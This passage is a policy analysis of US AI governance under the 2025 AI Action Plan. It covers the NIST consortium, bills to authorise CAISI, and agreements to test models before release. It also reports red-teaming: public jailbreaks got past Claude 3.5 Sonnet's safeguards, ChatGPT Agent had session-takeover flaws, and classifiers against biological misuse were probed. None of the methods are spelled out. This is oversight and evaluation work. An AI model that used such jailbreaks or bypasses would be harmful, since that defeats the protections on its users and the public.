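The White House kept the NIST center, by then called CAISI, and gave it a role in more than a dozen actions. Under the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, text from the AGORA policy database), the center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It was also to examine foreign systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" and study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

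The center was also to help other agencies run their own evaluations, meet with those agencies and outside researchers at least twice a year, and work on security standards for data centers. It would also help the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, with a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Outcome |
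|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the NIST center | Anthropic; OpenAI in a changed form | The renamed center, with many new tasks | Adopted |
| Build government capacity to test for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, ARI | Evaluations led by the center, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Require testing if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | No requirement | Left out |
| Reward companies for voluntary safety testing | TechNet | No tax credit or contract preference for testing | Left out |
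| Override state AI laws | TechNet, OpenAI, Google | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money | Altered |
| Expand public research resources | TechNet, Stanford, Google | More computing and data for researchers, with no dollar amounts | Adopted without a budget |
| Fund interpretability research | FAS and others | A program led by DARPA, with no dollar amount | Adopted without a budget |
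| Require bias audits and other civil rights safeguards | Civil rights groups | No such requirement; NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework | Left out |

The White House used government contracts as an incentive, but for a different purpose than TechNet had suggested. It wanted agencies to buy only from large language model developers who kept their systems free of "top-down ideological bias".

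The language on state laws was a compromise. Agencies were to limit discretionary AI funding for states whose rules might make it less effective, but the federal government was not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan doesn't define "prudent", so a state could not easily tell whether a new bill would cost it federal funding.

Trump later went further, signing an executive order against state AI laws and then proposing a national legislative framework. TechNet welcomed both. Linda Moore complained in its statement on the order that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and in its statement on the framework she saw "growing recognition" that federal legislation was essential. An executive order cannot provide the general preemption companies had requested, for the reason OpenAI had given.

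### Whose concerns the plan reflects

Three analyses covered the comments as a whole, and each measured something different.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, combined a close reading of 45 submissions with automated sorting of all 10,068. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label each commenter's type and general outlook on AI. In a preliminary comparison, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99 percent of the time on type and 85 percent on outlook. After some manual corrections, the dataset contained 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

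A June 2025 study found that industry mostly wanted light regulation and federal preemption, with Anthropic a notable exception in its emphasis on safety. Civil society put more weight on accountability and legal remedies. The study's close reading is better evidence for this contrast than its automated labels, which put individuals, universities, PepsiCo and every trade association in civil society and so would group TechNet's letter with EFF's. Because the study came out before the plan, it doesn't show which requests reached the final text.

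The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations. *AI in every home*, its analysis by Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan, found clear matches on worker training, energy and data centers, and collaboration between government and companies. The plan left out three common requests, which were guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. TechNet, an industry group, had also wanted the privacy law. The plan made opposing "woke AI" a top priority, although few organizations had asked for it.

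Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the topics in letters from different kinds of commenters with those in the plan, using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development, while individuals' worries about the effect of AI on their lives were less prominent. Topic modeling is good at detecting neglected subjects but poor at detecting who won an argument, because letters supporting and opposing preemption would both contain the vocabulary of state regulation.

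### Did the comments change the plan?

Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had sent comments in February (IST 2025), was likewise "heartened" to find issues it had raised in Trump's recent AI orders. As with NIST's misuse guidance, the resemblance alone does not show that these submissions changed what the White House wrote.

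Officials already held many of the views that companies urged on them. Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI development before anyone sent a comment, so a request for less regulation would have matched the plan even if nobody at OSTP had read the request. The Commerce Department also decided the future of the NIST center in June, seven weeks before the plan appeared. The comments may have influenced that decision, but the plan's mention of the center is not further evidence that they did.

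Some of the requests were not independent of each other. TechNet wanted agencies to speed up permits by "accelerating reviews, enforcing timelines, and promoting interagency coordination", almost exactly the words Anthropic had used five days earlier. TechNet and OpenAI, writing two days apart, both described a voluntary partnership in which the government would get "learnings and access, where appropriate". Anthropic and OpenAI are both TechNet members, and the most likely explanation is that text circulated among them and the association. An official who counted three letters in favor of an idea as independent support might therefore have overestimated how much support it had.

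The closest match among the safety items is between OpenAI's submission and the NIST center's work on foreign models. OpenAI wanted the government to compare American and foreign AI and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan assigns both tasks to the center in very similar terms. OpenAI's "front door" also resembles the Commerce Department's decision in June to make the center industry's main point of contact for testing. These similarities are better evidence of influence than a shared interest in research funding. Still, ARI had also recommended evaluating foreign models, and the release of DeepSeek R1 that January had made Chinese AI an obvious concern in Washington.

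Companies might also influence officials by supplying facts that the government lacks. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in public comments on AI, casts some doubt on whether this happens through citations. Industry commenters cited less evidence of every type than other groups, apart from individuals who offered little information, and relied mostly on websites. But businesses were the most likely to cite their own research, and the study attributes the risk to a few organizations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence. Anthropic's submission, which included unpublished tests of DeepSeek R1, shows why a few such comments could matter. The study did not record which policies each comment supported, so it cannot show whether the policies those organizations wanted were adopted.

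Better evidence would come from dated drafts of the plan, emails, meeting records, or testimony from the people who wrote it. A draft that changed soon after officials discussed a particular letter would be fairly convincing. The public is unlikely to see many such documents soon, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations. The submissions also carried a notice allowing the government to reuse their contents "without attribution", so even copied text may be uncredited.

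Without those records, the most informative case would be an unusual request from a single commenter that went against the administration's known views but still appeared in the plan. The DARPA program partly fits, since Vice President JD Vance had recently disparaged "hand-wringing about safety". But IFP found a cluster of recommendations for defense research on making AI more reliable, explainable and secure. The program therefore suggests that several groups supported technical safety research, but it doesn't show which of them influenced the plan.

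### Progress by late 2026

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on implementation and asked what obstacles agencies faced and how Congress could help.

The NIST center has made the most visible progress on evaluating models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, as the plan called for. It has since evaluated newer Chinese models. It also revised its earlier testing agreements to fit the plan and signed new ones with three more developers.

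NIST has also worked on the science of measurement, through its relaunched consortium and its draft on measuring uplift. The draft addresses a weakness in security testing, because a model can answer dangerous questions correctly without helping anyone who already has a search engine and a textbook. NIST is still taking comments on the draft, so agencies do not yet have settled guidance on uplift.

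Progress on interpretability and control is harder to judge. The plan set no budget, deadline or technical target for the DARPA program, so there is no agreed way to tell whether the government has delivered it. The White House also planned to prioritize these subjects in a new national strategy for AI research. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the government had already collected comments in May 2025 on that strategy, which was meant to guide federal research for three to five years. Agencies can use a strategy to decide what to favor within their existing budgets, but Congress sets those budgets. The evaluation work had an easier start because the NIST center already had staff and agreements with two developers when the plan came out.

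## The NIST consortium on AI safety

On February 8, 2024, the Commerce Department launched the consortium as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), with more than 200 member organizations. NIST described it as the largest collection of AI testing teams to date. Its first topics, which came from Executive Order 14110, were red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for synthetic content. The consortium has since changed its name and topics, and outsiders still can't easily tell what its members have produced together.

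### Members

More than 600 organizations sent letters of interest between November 2023 and January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and membership had passed 280 by March 2025. NIST (2026) gave the same membership figure at the relaunch in May 2026. NIST selected organizations with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and announced no quota for any kind of member. Slightly more than half of the 224 names on the first list, from NIST (2024), are companies.

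| Type of member | Number (approximate) | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% | OpenAI, Bank of America, Deere & Company |
| Nonprofits and institutes | 52 | 23% | METR, Center for AI Safety, UnidosUS |
| Universities | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Ohio State |
| Trade and industry groups | 14 | 6% | Information Technology Industry Council, National Retail Federation |
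| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | California, Kansas, the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency |

Some members fit more than one row. MLCommons, for example, is a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, but companies make up much of its membership.

Only a few of the companies train frontier models. The rest include about ten banks and other financial firms, Pfizer, BP and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. The nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and civil rights groups. TechNet is not on the list, although several of its members are.

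NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects statements from consortium members, some of which read like advertising. Members gave various reasons for joining. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wanted to advance the science of evaluation. Adobe hoped to work on authenticating digital content, a field in which it already led an industry initiative and promoted an open standard. Amazon wanted to help "inform international standards in the interest of our customers". Citadel AI, a Japanese startup, described its testing software, and Backpack Healthcare introduced itself as the consortium's only pediatric mental health company.

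### Contributions and control

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and contributes in kind. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), named no membership fee. PolicyRisk's summary of the relaunch notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), describes joining as free. Membership therefore mainly requires staff time, which a large company can spare more easily than a small nonprofit.

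NIST controls the consortium's agenda. On the application page, it warns applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". If the consortium takes up national security research, NIST alone will choose who joins the groups working on it, according to PolicyRisk.

NIST also has the most say over publication. It issues guidance under its own name and clears members' opinion articles. It has less control over zero drafts, because standards organizations can rewrite them.

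NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent", but it now offers the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. Confidentiality makes sense for a company's unreleased model or the details of a chemical weapons test, but it is harder to justify for a list of projects, especially when the aim is to produce methods that everyone can use.

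### What the consortium has produced

Some of NIST's published guidance, including the 2024 and 2025 drafts on misuse risk, covers the consortium's original topics. The drafts are weak evidence of joint research by members, because NIST also invited public comments on them and did not attribute any change to a particular contributor. The members first met in person at the University of Maryland on December 7, 2024, ten months after the launch, and reviewed their work so far.

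The plans for 2026 are easier to assess. NIST assigned the work to six task groups:

| Task group | Planned output | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Zero drafts of standards | Drafting and consultation |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tool kit for NIST's program on assessing AI's risks and impacts | Probably joint research |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked account of gaps and open questions in evaluation | Discussion |
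| BENGAL, on bias and other limitations of generative AI | Ways to reduce misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Research with an intelligence research agency |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Compiling existing practice |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared insights on measurement | Discussion |

Only two of the six groups have plans that clearly go beyond pooling what members already know. The BENGAL group, which works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), is the better example, since its members would have to test whether remedies work. The annotation group could also generate new data if members label the same AI outputs and compare their judgments, but it is unclear from NIST's short description how the group will work.

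Discussion and drafting can still be useful. A common template can be written without experiments, and it would let a hospital compare two vendors' systems without deciphering two formats. The zero draft on testing was already under way in September 2025, when TechNet commented on it, so the consortium should not get sole credit for the result. Where NIST has built a test with a member, as in its chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, it worked through an agreement with that company.

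### New instructions and a new name

In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report. NIST also asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The agreement no longer included labeling synthetic content or developing tools to authenticate content and track its origin.

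Ideological bias, the new priority, is harder to measure than some of what it replaced. A researcher can count how often a hiring system rejects qualified men and qualified women, even if people disagree about how large a difference is acceptable. To measure ideological bias, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a neutral answer to a political question.

It is less clear how much the members' work changed. NIST's public page, updated that same month, still listed authenticating digital content among the consortium's tasks. It was also among the focus areas announced in May 2026, along with cybersecurity, health care, agriculture and monitoring after release. The BENGAL group now works on misinformation, another subject the 2025 revision seemed to downgrade.

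The changes to the list of skills were more lasting. The 2023 notice named 17 areas of expertise, while the application page had 11 in October 2026. Besides the three terms reported in 2025, NIST had removed trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which study how people and institutions affect a system's behavior, and had added security vulnerabilities. Evaluation and interpretability remained, so a member could continue much of its technical safety research under another heading, but a civil rights group that had joined to work on discrimination would have more trouble finding a heading that fit its work.

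NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on May 29, 2026. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing move away from safety and traced it to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. The consortium's aims now include promoting the use of American AI systems. This can conflict with measuring those systems' flaws, because a test that exposes a serious weakness in an American model would make the model harder to promote.

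NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the work had slowed beforehand. The consortium was still accepting applications in October. By then, NIST had rewritten the application page to describe its subject as "super intelligence".

### Bills to put the NIST center into law

The Commerce Department created the NIST center without a specific act of Congress. A later secretary could therefore rename it, cut it back or close it. Companies and trade groups have been asking Congress since 2024 to give the center a firmer legal basis.

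Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which belongs to the consortium, urged Congress that year to provide authority and money through the Future of AI Innovation Act. In July 2024 nearly 50 organizations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several advocacy groups, asked congressional leaders to authorize the center. They argued that this would let companies of all sizes keep a voice in standards and would help businesses that could not develop their own tests. They also worried that other countries would set the standards if the United States did not.

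These arguments are reasonable, and they also fit the companies' interests. A center that relies on voluntary agreements gives AI developers technical help and a say in the methods without giving NIST the power to stop a release.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the 2024 bill by voice vote, as MeriTalk reported, but it did not become law. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a new version, *S. 3952* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on February 26, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the same committee. The sponsors presented it as consistent with Trump's policy, and Senator Todd Young's office (2026) said it reflected priorities in the AI Action Plan.

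Supporters of the bill gave their reasons in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). SIIA complained that the UK AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill for creating federal testing infrastructure and a consortium on AI safety best practices.

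The House has its own bill, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize the center under another new name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The center could test models under voluntary agreements but would get no regulatory or enforcement power. The provision would expire after five years.

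The confidentiality terms favor companies. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections should make companies more candid, but they could also prevent a state regulator from acting on a weakness that a company has admitted to the center. The director could publish the center's own evaluations but would not have to.

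The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorize $20 million a year, compared with the up to $10 million Congress provided for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts. Committee chairman Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center might need even more than the amendments offered. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money each year.

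After the committee vote, the House bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also included the center in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader discussion draft that would override many state AI laws. This could help the center if the broader proposal succeeds, but it would also tie a fairly popular measure to a much more divisive one.

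The House committee's bill would require the director to seek advice from outside organizations, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits, but would not require a standing consortium.

### Breadth, delay and company influence

The consortium's broad membership is most useful for questions that depend on where people use AI. Banks know which errors would let a fraudster through, and hospitals know which ones a tired doctor might miss. Developers can build tests without this knowledge, but they are more likely to measure the wrong thing. Broad membership helps less with the most dangerous capabilities, because few members have the necessary models, expertise or security clearances.

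A large membership also takes a lot of administrative work. For the relaunch, NIST had to send contract amendments to every original member with an active agreement. Members' new employees cannot participate until NIST completes another amendment naming them, and NIST planned to handle those changes only after the current round. But size probably explains only part of the delay, since NIST had recruited its first 200 members within about three months of the founding notice. The longer interruption came after a change of administration and after the consortium's aims were rewritten, which would have disrupted a smaller group as well.

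Companies could dominate the consortium. Companies and trade groups made up about 58 percent of the first membership list, and they can generally afford to send more people to meetings than other members can. But their interests differ. A bank buying a model may want disclosures that its developer would prefer to avoid, and firms that sell audits or testing tools gain from stricter methods. The risk is greater inside a task group where a few developers have most of the relevant data and the other members cannot check their claims. NIST's staff can correct for this if they know enough to challenge the developers, which depends partly on funding and hiring.

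The clearest case so far of outside pressure changing the consortium's work came from the government. The 2025 instructions dropped the authentication of digital content, although Adobe, a large company, had a commercial interest in it.

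## Agreements to test unreleased models

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the NIST center, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The center would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body with its own testing program, to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

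The agreements left the most important decisions to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the center could do little if a company delivered a model late or not at all. A company could also release a model despite bad test results. NIST announced no minimum testing time and did not define a "major" model, so a company could decide that an update was too small to count as one.

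NIST summarized the terms in a few paragraphs of a press release and did not commit there to publishing any test results. The best public evidence of how the agreements worked comes from two joint tests that the US and UK institutes published in late 2024, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other of OpenAI's o1.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The two institutes tested a version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the company released the model on December 5, 2024. The institutes published the results on December 18.

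The test version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the time allowed only as "a limited period of access". The exact length would help readers interpret the results, because a low score means much less after three days of testing than after three months.

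The testers worked in five steps:

1. They ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They went back to the practice set to reduce the remaining errors.
5. They ran the full set again and wrote up the results.

Most of these steps were attempts to get the model to perform as well as it could. People who use a model for months learn how to get better results from it, so testers who rely on its first results will probably underestimate what it can do.

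The tests covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. For the cybersecurity and software tasks, o1 worked as an agent. It issued commands on an isolated virtual computer, receiving the output of each before issuing the next, until it completed the task or ran out of steps. The testers gave the same tasks to four models that were already available (GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) so they could estimate what o1 would add to the tools an attacker already had.

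The US center also compared o1 with people, using the time the first human team took to solve each hacking challenge in a competition, the scores of PhD-level biologists, and the best human entries on public machine learning leaderboards.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
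| UK: hacking challenges for an apprentice with one to three years' experience | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models, where 100% matches the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the center concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except on challenges involving cryptography. That exception is based on three challenges that only o1 solved, one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third only once. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

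The institutes give o1's apprentice-level score as 36 percent in their detailed findings but as 46 percent in their overview of the cybersecurity tests. NIST gives 36 percent in its summary. There were only 13 challenges at that level, so the difference is about one challenge.

In biology, the US center used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. o1 scored below human experts on four of the five question sets and roughly matched them on the fifth, which involved reading tables. Software tools improved its results, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The center then rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without the answer choices, and scores generally fell. The models had probably answered some of the original questions correctly by ruling out bad options, which wouldn't help someone in a laboratory. The UK institute kept its biology results private.

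The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release. They spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person, so a user with a larger budget might get better results. They also tried only a few ways of setting the model up as an agent.

The earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests how much the scores depended on the setup. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November, Sonnet solved 36 percent of the UK's apprentice-level challenges. In the o1 report a month later, it solved 46 percent. Its score for improving machine learning models fell from 57 percent to at most 49 percent. The institutes may have changed their procedures between the tests, or the version Anthropic provided before release may have differed slightly from the final one.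 Sonnet's apprentice-level score changed by as much as the gap between Sonnet and o1, so that gap is not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 Anthropic was talking to US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities.

### Fixes after the 2025 tests

The published results of the 2024 tests describe weaknesses but not how the companies addressed them. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes that included some of the fixes.

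The NIST center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf, and later tried to break into the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed them within one business day.

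The UK institute spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and further trained some of its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous content.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after release. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reported patching some weaknesses individually and improving its detection of disguised requests. One discovery led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

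Both companies gave testers help that an ordinary attacker would not have. Anthropic provided internal documentation, models without safeguards, and the scores its classifiers assigned during testing. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts while the UK institute worked. Such access lets testers find more problems in a short time, but an outsider would have difficulty finding some of them. OpenAI wrote that by the end of the UK work, developing a general way around its full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have gotten a real attacker banned.

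These are the companies' own accounts, and neither listed the reported flaws it left unfixed. The details are still fairly persuasive, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have thanked the testers without admitting that it had to redesign a safeguard. Anthropic mostly credits the two institutes together, so it is hard to tell how much the NIST center contributed to its fixes, but OpenAI clearly credits the center with finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

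OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can be more useful than a single test before release. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this, since the center found the flaws in a product already in use. Under an agreement limited to testing before release, the center would have missed them.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the earlier agreements, they cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. The center had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

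NIST described the renegotiated terms only in general, so it is unclear how the companies' obligations changed. The agreements' stated purpose did change. In 2024 NIST emphasized safe and trustworthy AI, but in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* it emphasized national security and wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". A company could probably do much the same technical work for either purpose, although tests for discrimination, for example, would fit the new one poorly.

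The center disclosed that developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, testers learn that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could answer without it. They need to know both because an attacker may bypass the safeguard or steal the model. In the earlier Sonnet test, US testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

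The new agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or foreign hacking methods to write more realistic tasks and check the answers. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. But the public can't examine classified results, and company engineers without a security clearance may not receive a full explanation of a problem they have to fix.

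By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests done after release. Only a few of the results are public. Most of the model evaluations NIST has published since 2025 cover Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from August 2026.

The Commerce Department later removed the May 5 announcement from its website. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relied on a Reuters report, the link first led to an error message and then to the center's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Next Web read it as a sign of disagreement inside the government but said the program had not necessarily ended.

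The removal did little to hide the agreements, because NIST had already emailed the announcement to subscribers and the text is now on its website. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that officials wanted to withdraw from the agreements.

The Next Web also reported a more substantial concern, that early access could make the government a target for foreign spies. The danger depends on where the model runs. If testers send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers, a spy who breaks into the government's systems might get the test results but not the model. If the developer installs a copy in a government facility for classified work, the government has to protect the model too.

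### Meta

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement. The government was pressing it to sign and had exchanged confidential emails with the company, according to a New York Times report relayed by Herald Corp. Meta's response, reported in Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), suggested that it objected to some of the details rather than to testing itself. Meta does not appear to have announced a signed agreement since.

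In the meantime, Meta has published tests of its own. It evaluated its Muse Spark model, with and without safeguards, for risks that included cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Meta promised that its reports on such tests would explain its release decisions and describe where its testing had fallen short. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages and gives far more detail than the center usually publishes about an American model. However, Meta chose the tests, judged the results and decided what to disclose.

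On September 29, 2026, Meta signed a voluntary accord at the White House along with Google, OpenAI, xAI and others (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Outside auditors could still find problems that Meta's staff had missed, but the accord did not commit Meta to giving the NIST center its models, so it can't replace a testing agreement.

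Meta's case shows how much the government can do without a law. Officials can repeatedly ask a company to sign an agreement and tell the press that it has not signed. This puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation or wants federal contracts, but would put less on a developer with few government customers.

### Staff, money and leadership

The center's budget of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 is only slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet together spent on federal lobbying in three months of that year. NIST did not give the center's headcount when it announced the testing agreements, so SIIA's tenfold comparison with the UK institute is still the best available guide to the center's size.

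Cost already limited the testing in 2024. The center had o1 answer each of 33 biology questions 20 times and graded the most common answer, which raised the model's score to the level of human experts. It did not repeat this with a related set of 600 questions because of the cost, so the public doesn't know whether o1 would have improved as much on the larger set.

The center's workload has grown. It now has agreements with five developers instead of two, and it conducted more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. Specialists borrowed from other agencies help, but they have other jobs. If several companies plan releases for the same month, the center will have to test some models less thoroughly or ask a company to wait, and the company can refuse.

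The center's leadership has also been unstable. Elizabeth Kelly was its director when it signed the first agreements. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, took over and was reportedly pushed out after four days. Axios did not report a reason. Chris Fall replaced him and was in charge when the center announced the May agreements.

Burns's removal probably made the center a somewhat less attractive partner. Developers share information that their competitors would like to have, so they want to know who will be responsible for it next year. Burns also knew a frontier developer from the inside, and other experts might now hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a post that could end within a week. But OpenAI or Google might have been uncomfortable sharing secrets with someone who had recently worked for a competitor. Testing continued after his removal, and three more companies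 soon signed, which suggests that developers care more about the technical staff and the access to classified expertise than about who the director is.

The center may also lose some of its standing as industry's main contact in the government. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force will also reach out to AI companies. With Clayton's support, the center could more easily get classified information and the attention of senior officials. But if companies can take their concerns directly to him, they may have less reason to cooperate with a small office in NIST.

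### What a test can establish

A test result is most reliable when the model succeeds. If a model breaks into a properly designed test system, it can do so under those conditions, however short the test was. Failure is harder to interpret. In the US hacking challenges, o1 kept solving additional problems after the other models had mostly leveled off, and it might have solved more if the testers had not stopped each attempt at 100 messages. The UK institute acknowledged that it could not determine the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had.

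The center found two serious security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them, but no amount of testing could have shown that there were no others. Repeated testing can still provide some reassurance if skilled testers need more and more effort to find a new problem, as OpenAI reported of the UK institute's work.

A test result also applies only to the version the testers received. A developer may add safeguards afterward, which would reduce the risk, or improve the model's use of tools, which could increase it. The o1 testers expected that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of their tests. Retesting the final version would show the effect of these changes, but a company usually finishes its model shortly before release, when it has the least time to wait for results.

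Tests that find no problems are less informative when developers control access to the model. Whether a company provides a model late to hide something or because its engineers are behind schedule, testers have less time and will probably find fewer problems. An outsider who learns only that the government tested a model can't distinguish a thorough test from a hurried one. Publishing the length of access, the version tested and any later changes would make this much easier, without requiring a company to reveal how its model works. The framework that followed the June 2026 executive order includes a 30-day access window.

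A developer can also decline a test altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern inside the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The US center also needs a developer's permission, so its earlier work with a company does not guarantee access to the next model.

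An unfavorable test result does not stop a release, even when it arrives beforehand. Before releasing the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024, Anthropic learned that testers could get past the model's safeguards, and it released the model anyway. That decision may have been reasonable, because other companies' models had similar weaknesses, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions, and safeguards inside a model are not a developer's only protection against misuse. But the decision was Anthropic's to make, and the public did not see the findings until four weeks later.

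The government has more say over what it buys. The center has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. The memorandum is meant to support evaluations of models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI. An agency could refuse to use a model that performed badly. But a developer that sells mainly to private customers might lose less by giving up federal sales than by delaying a release.

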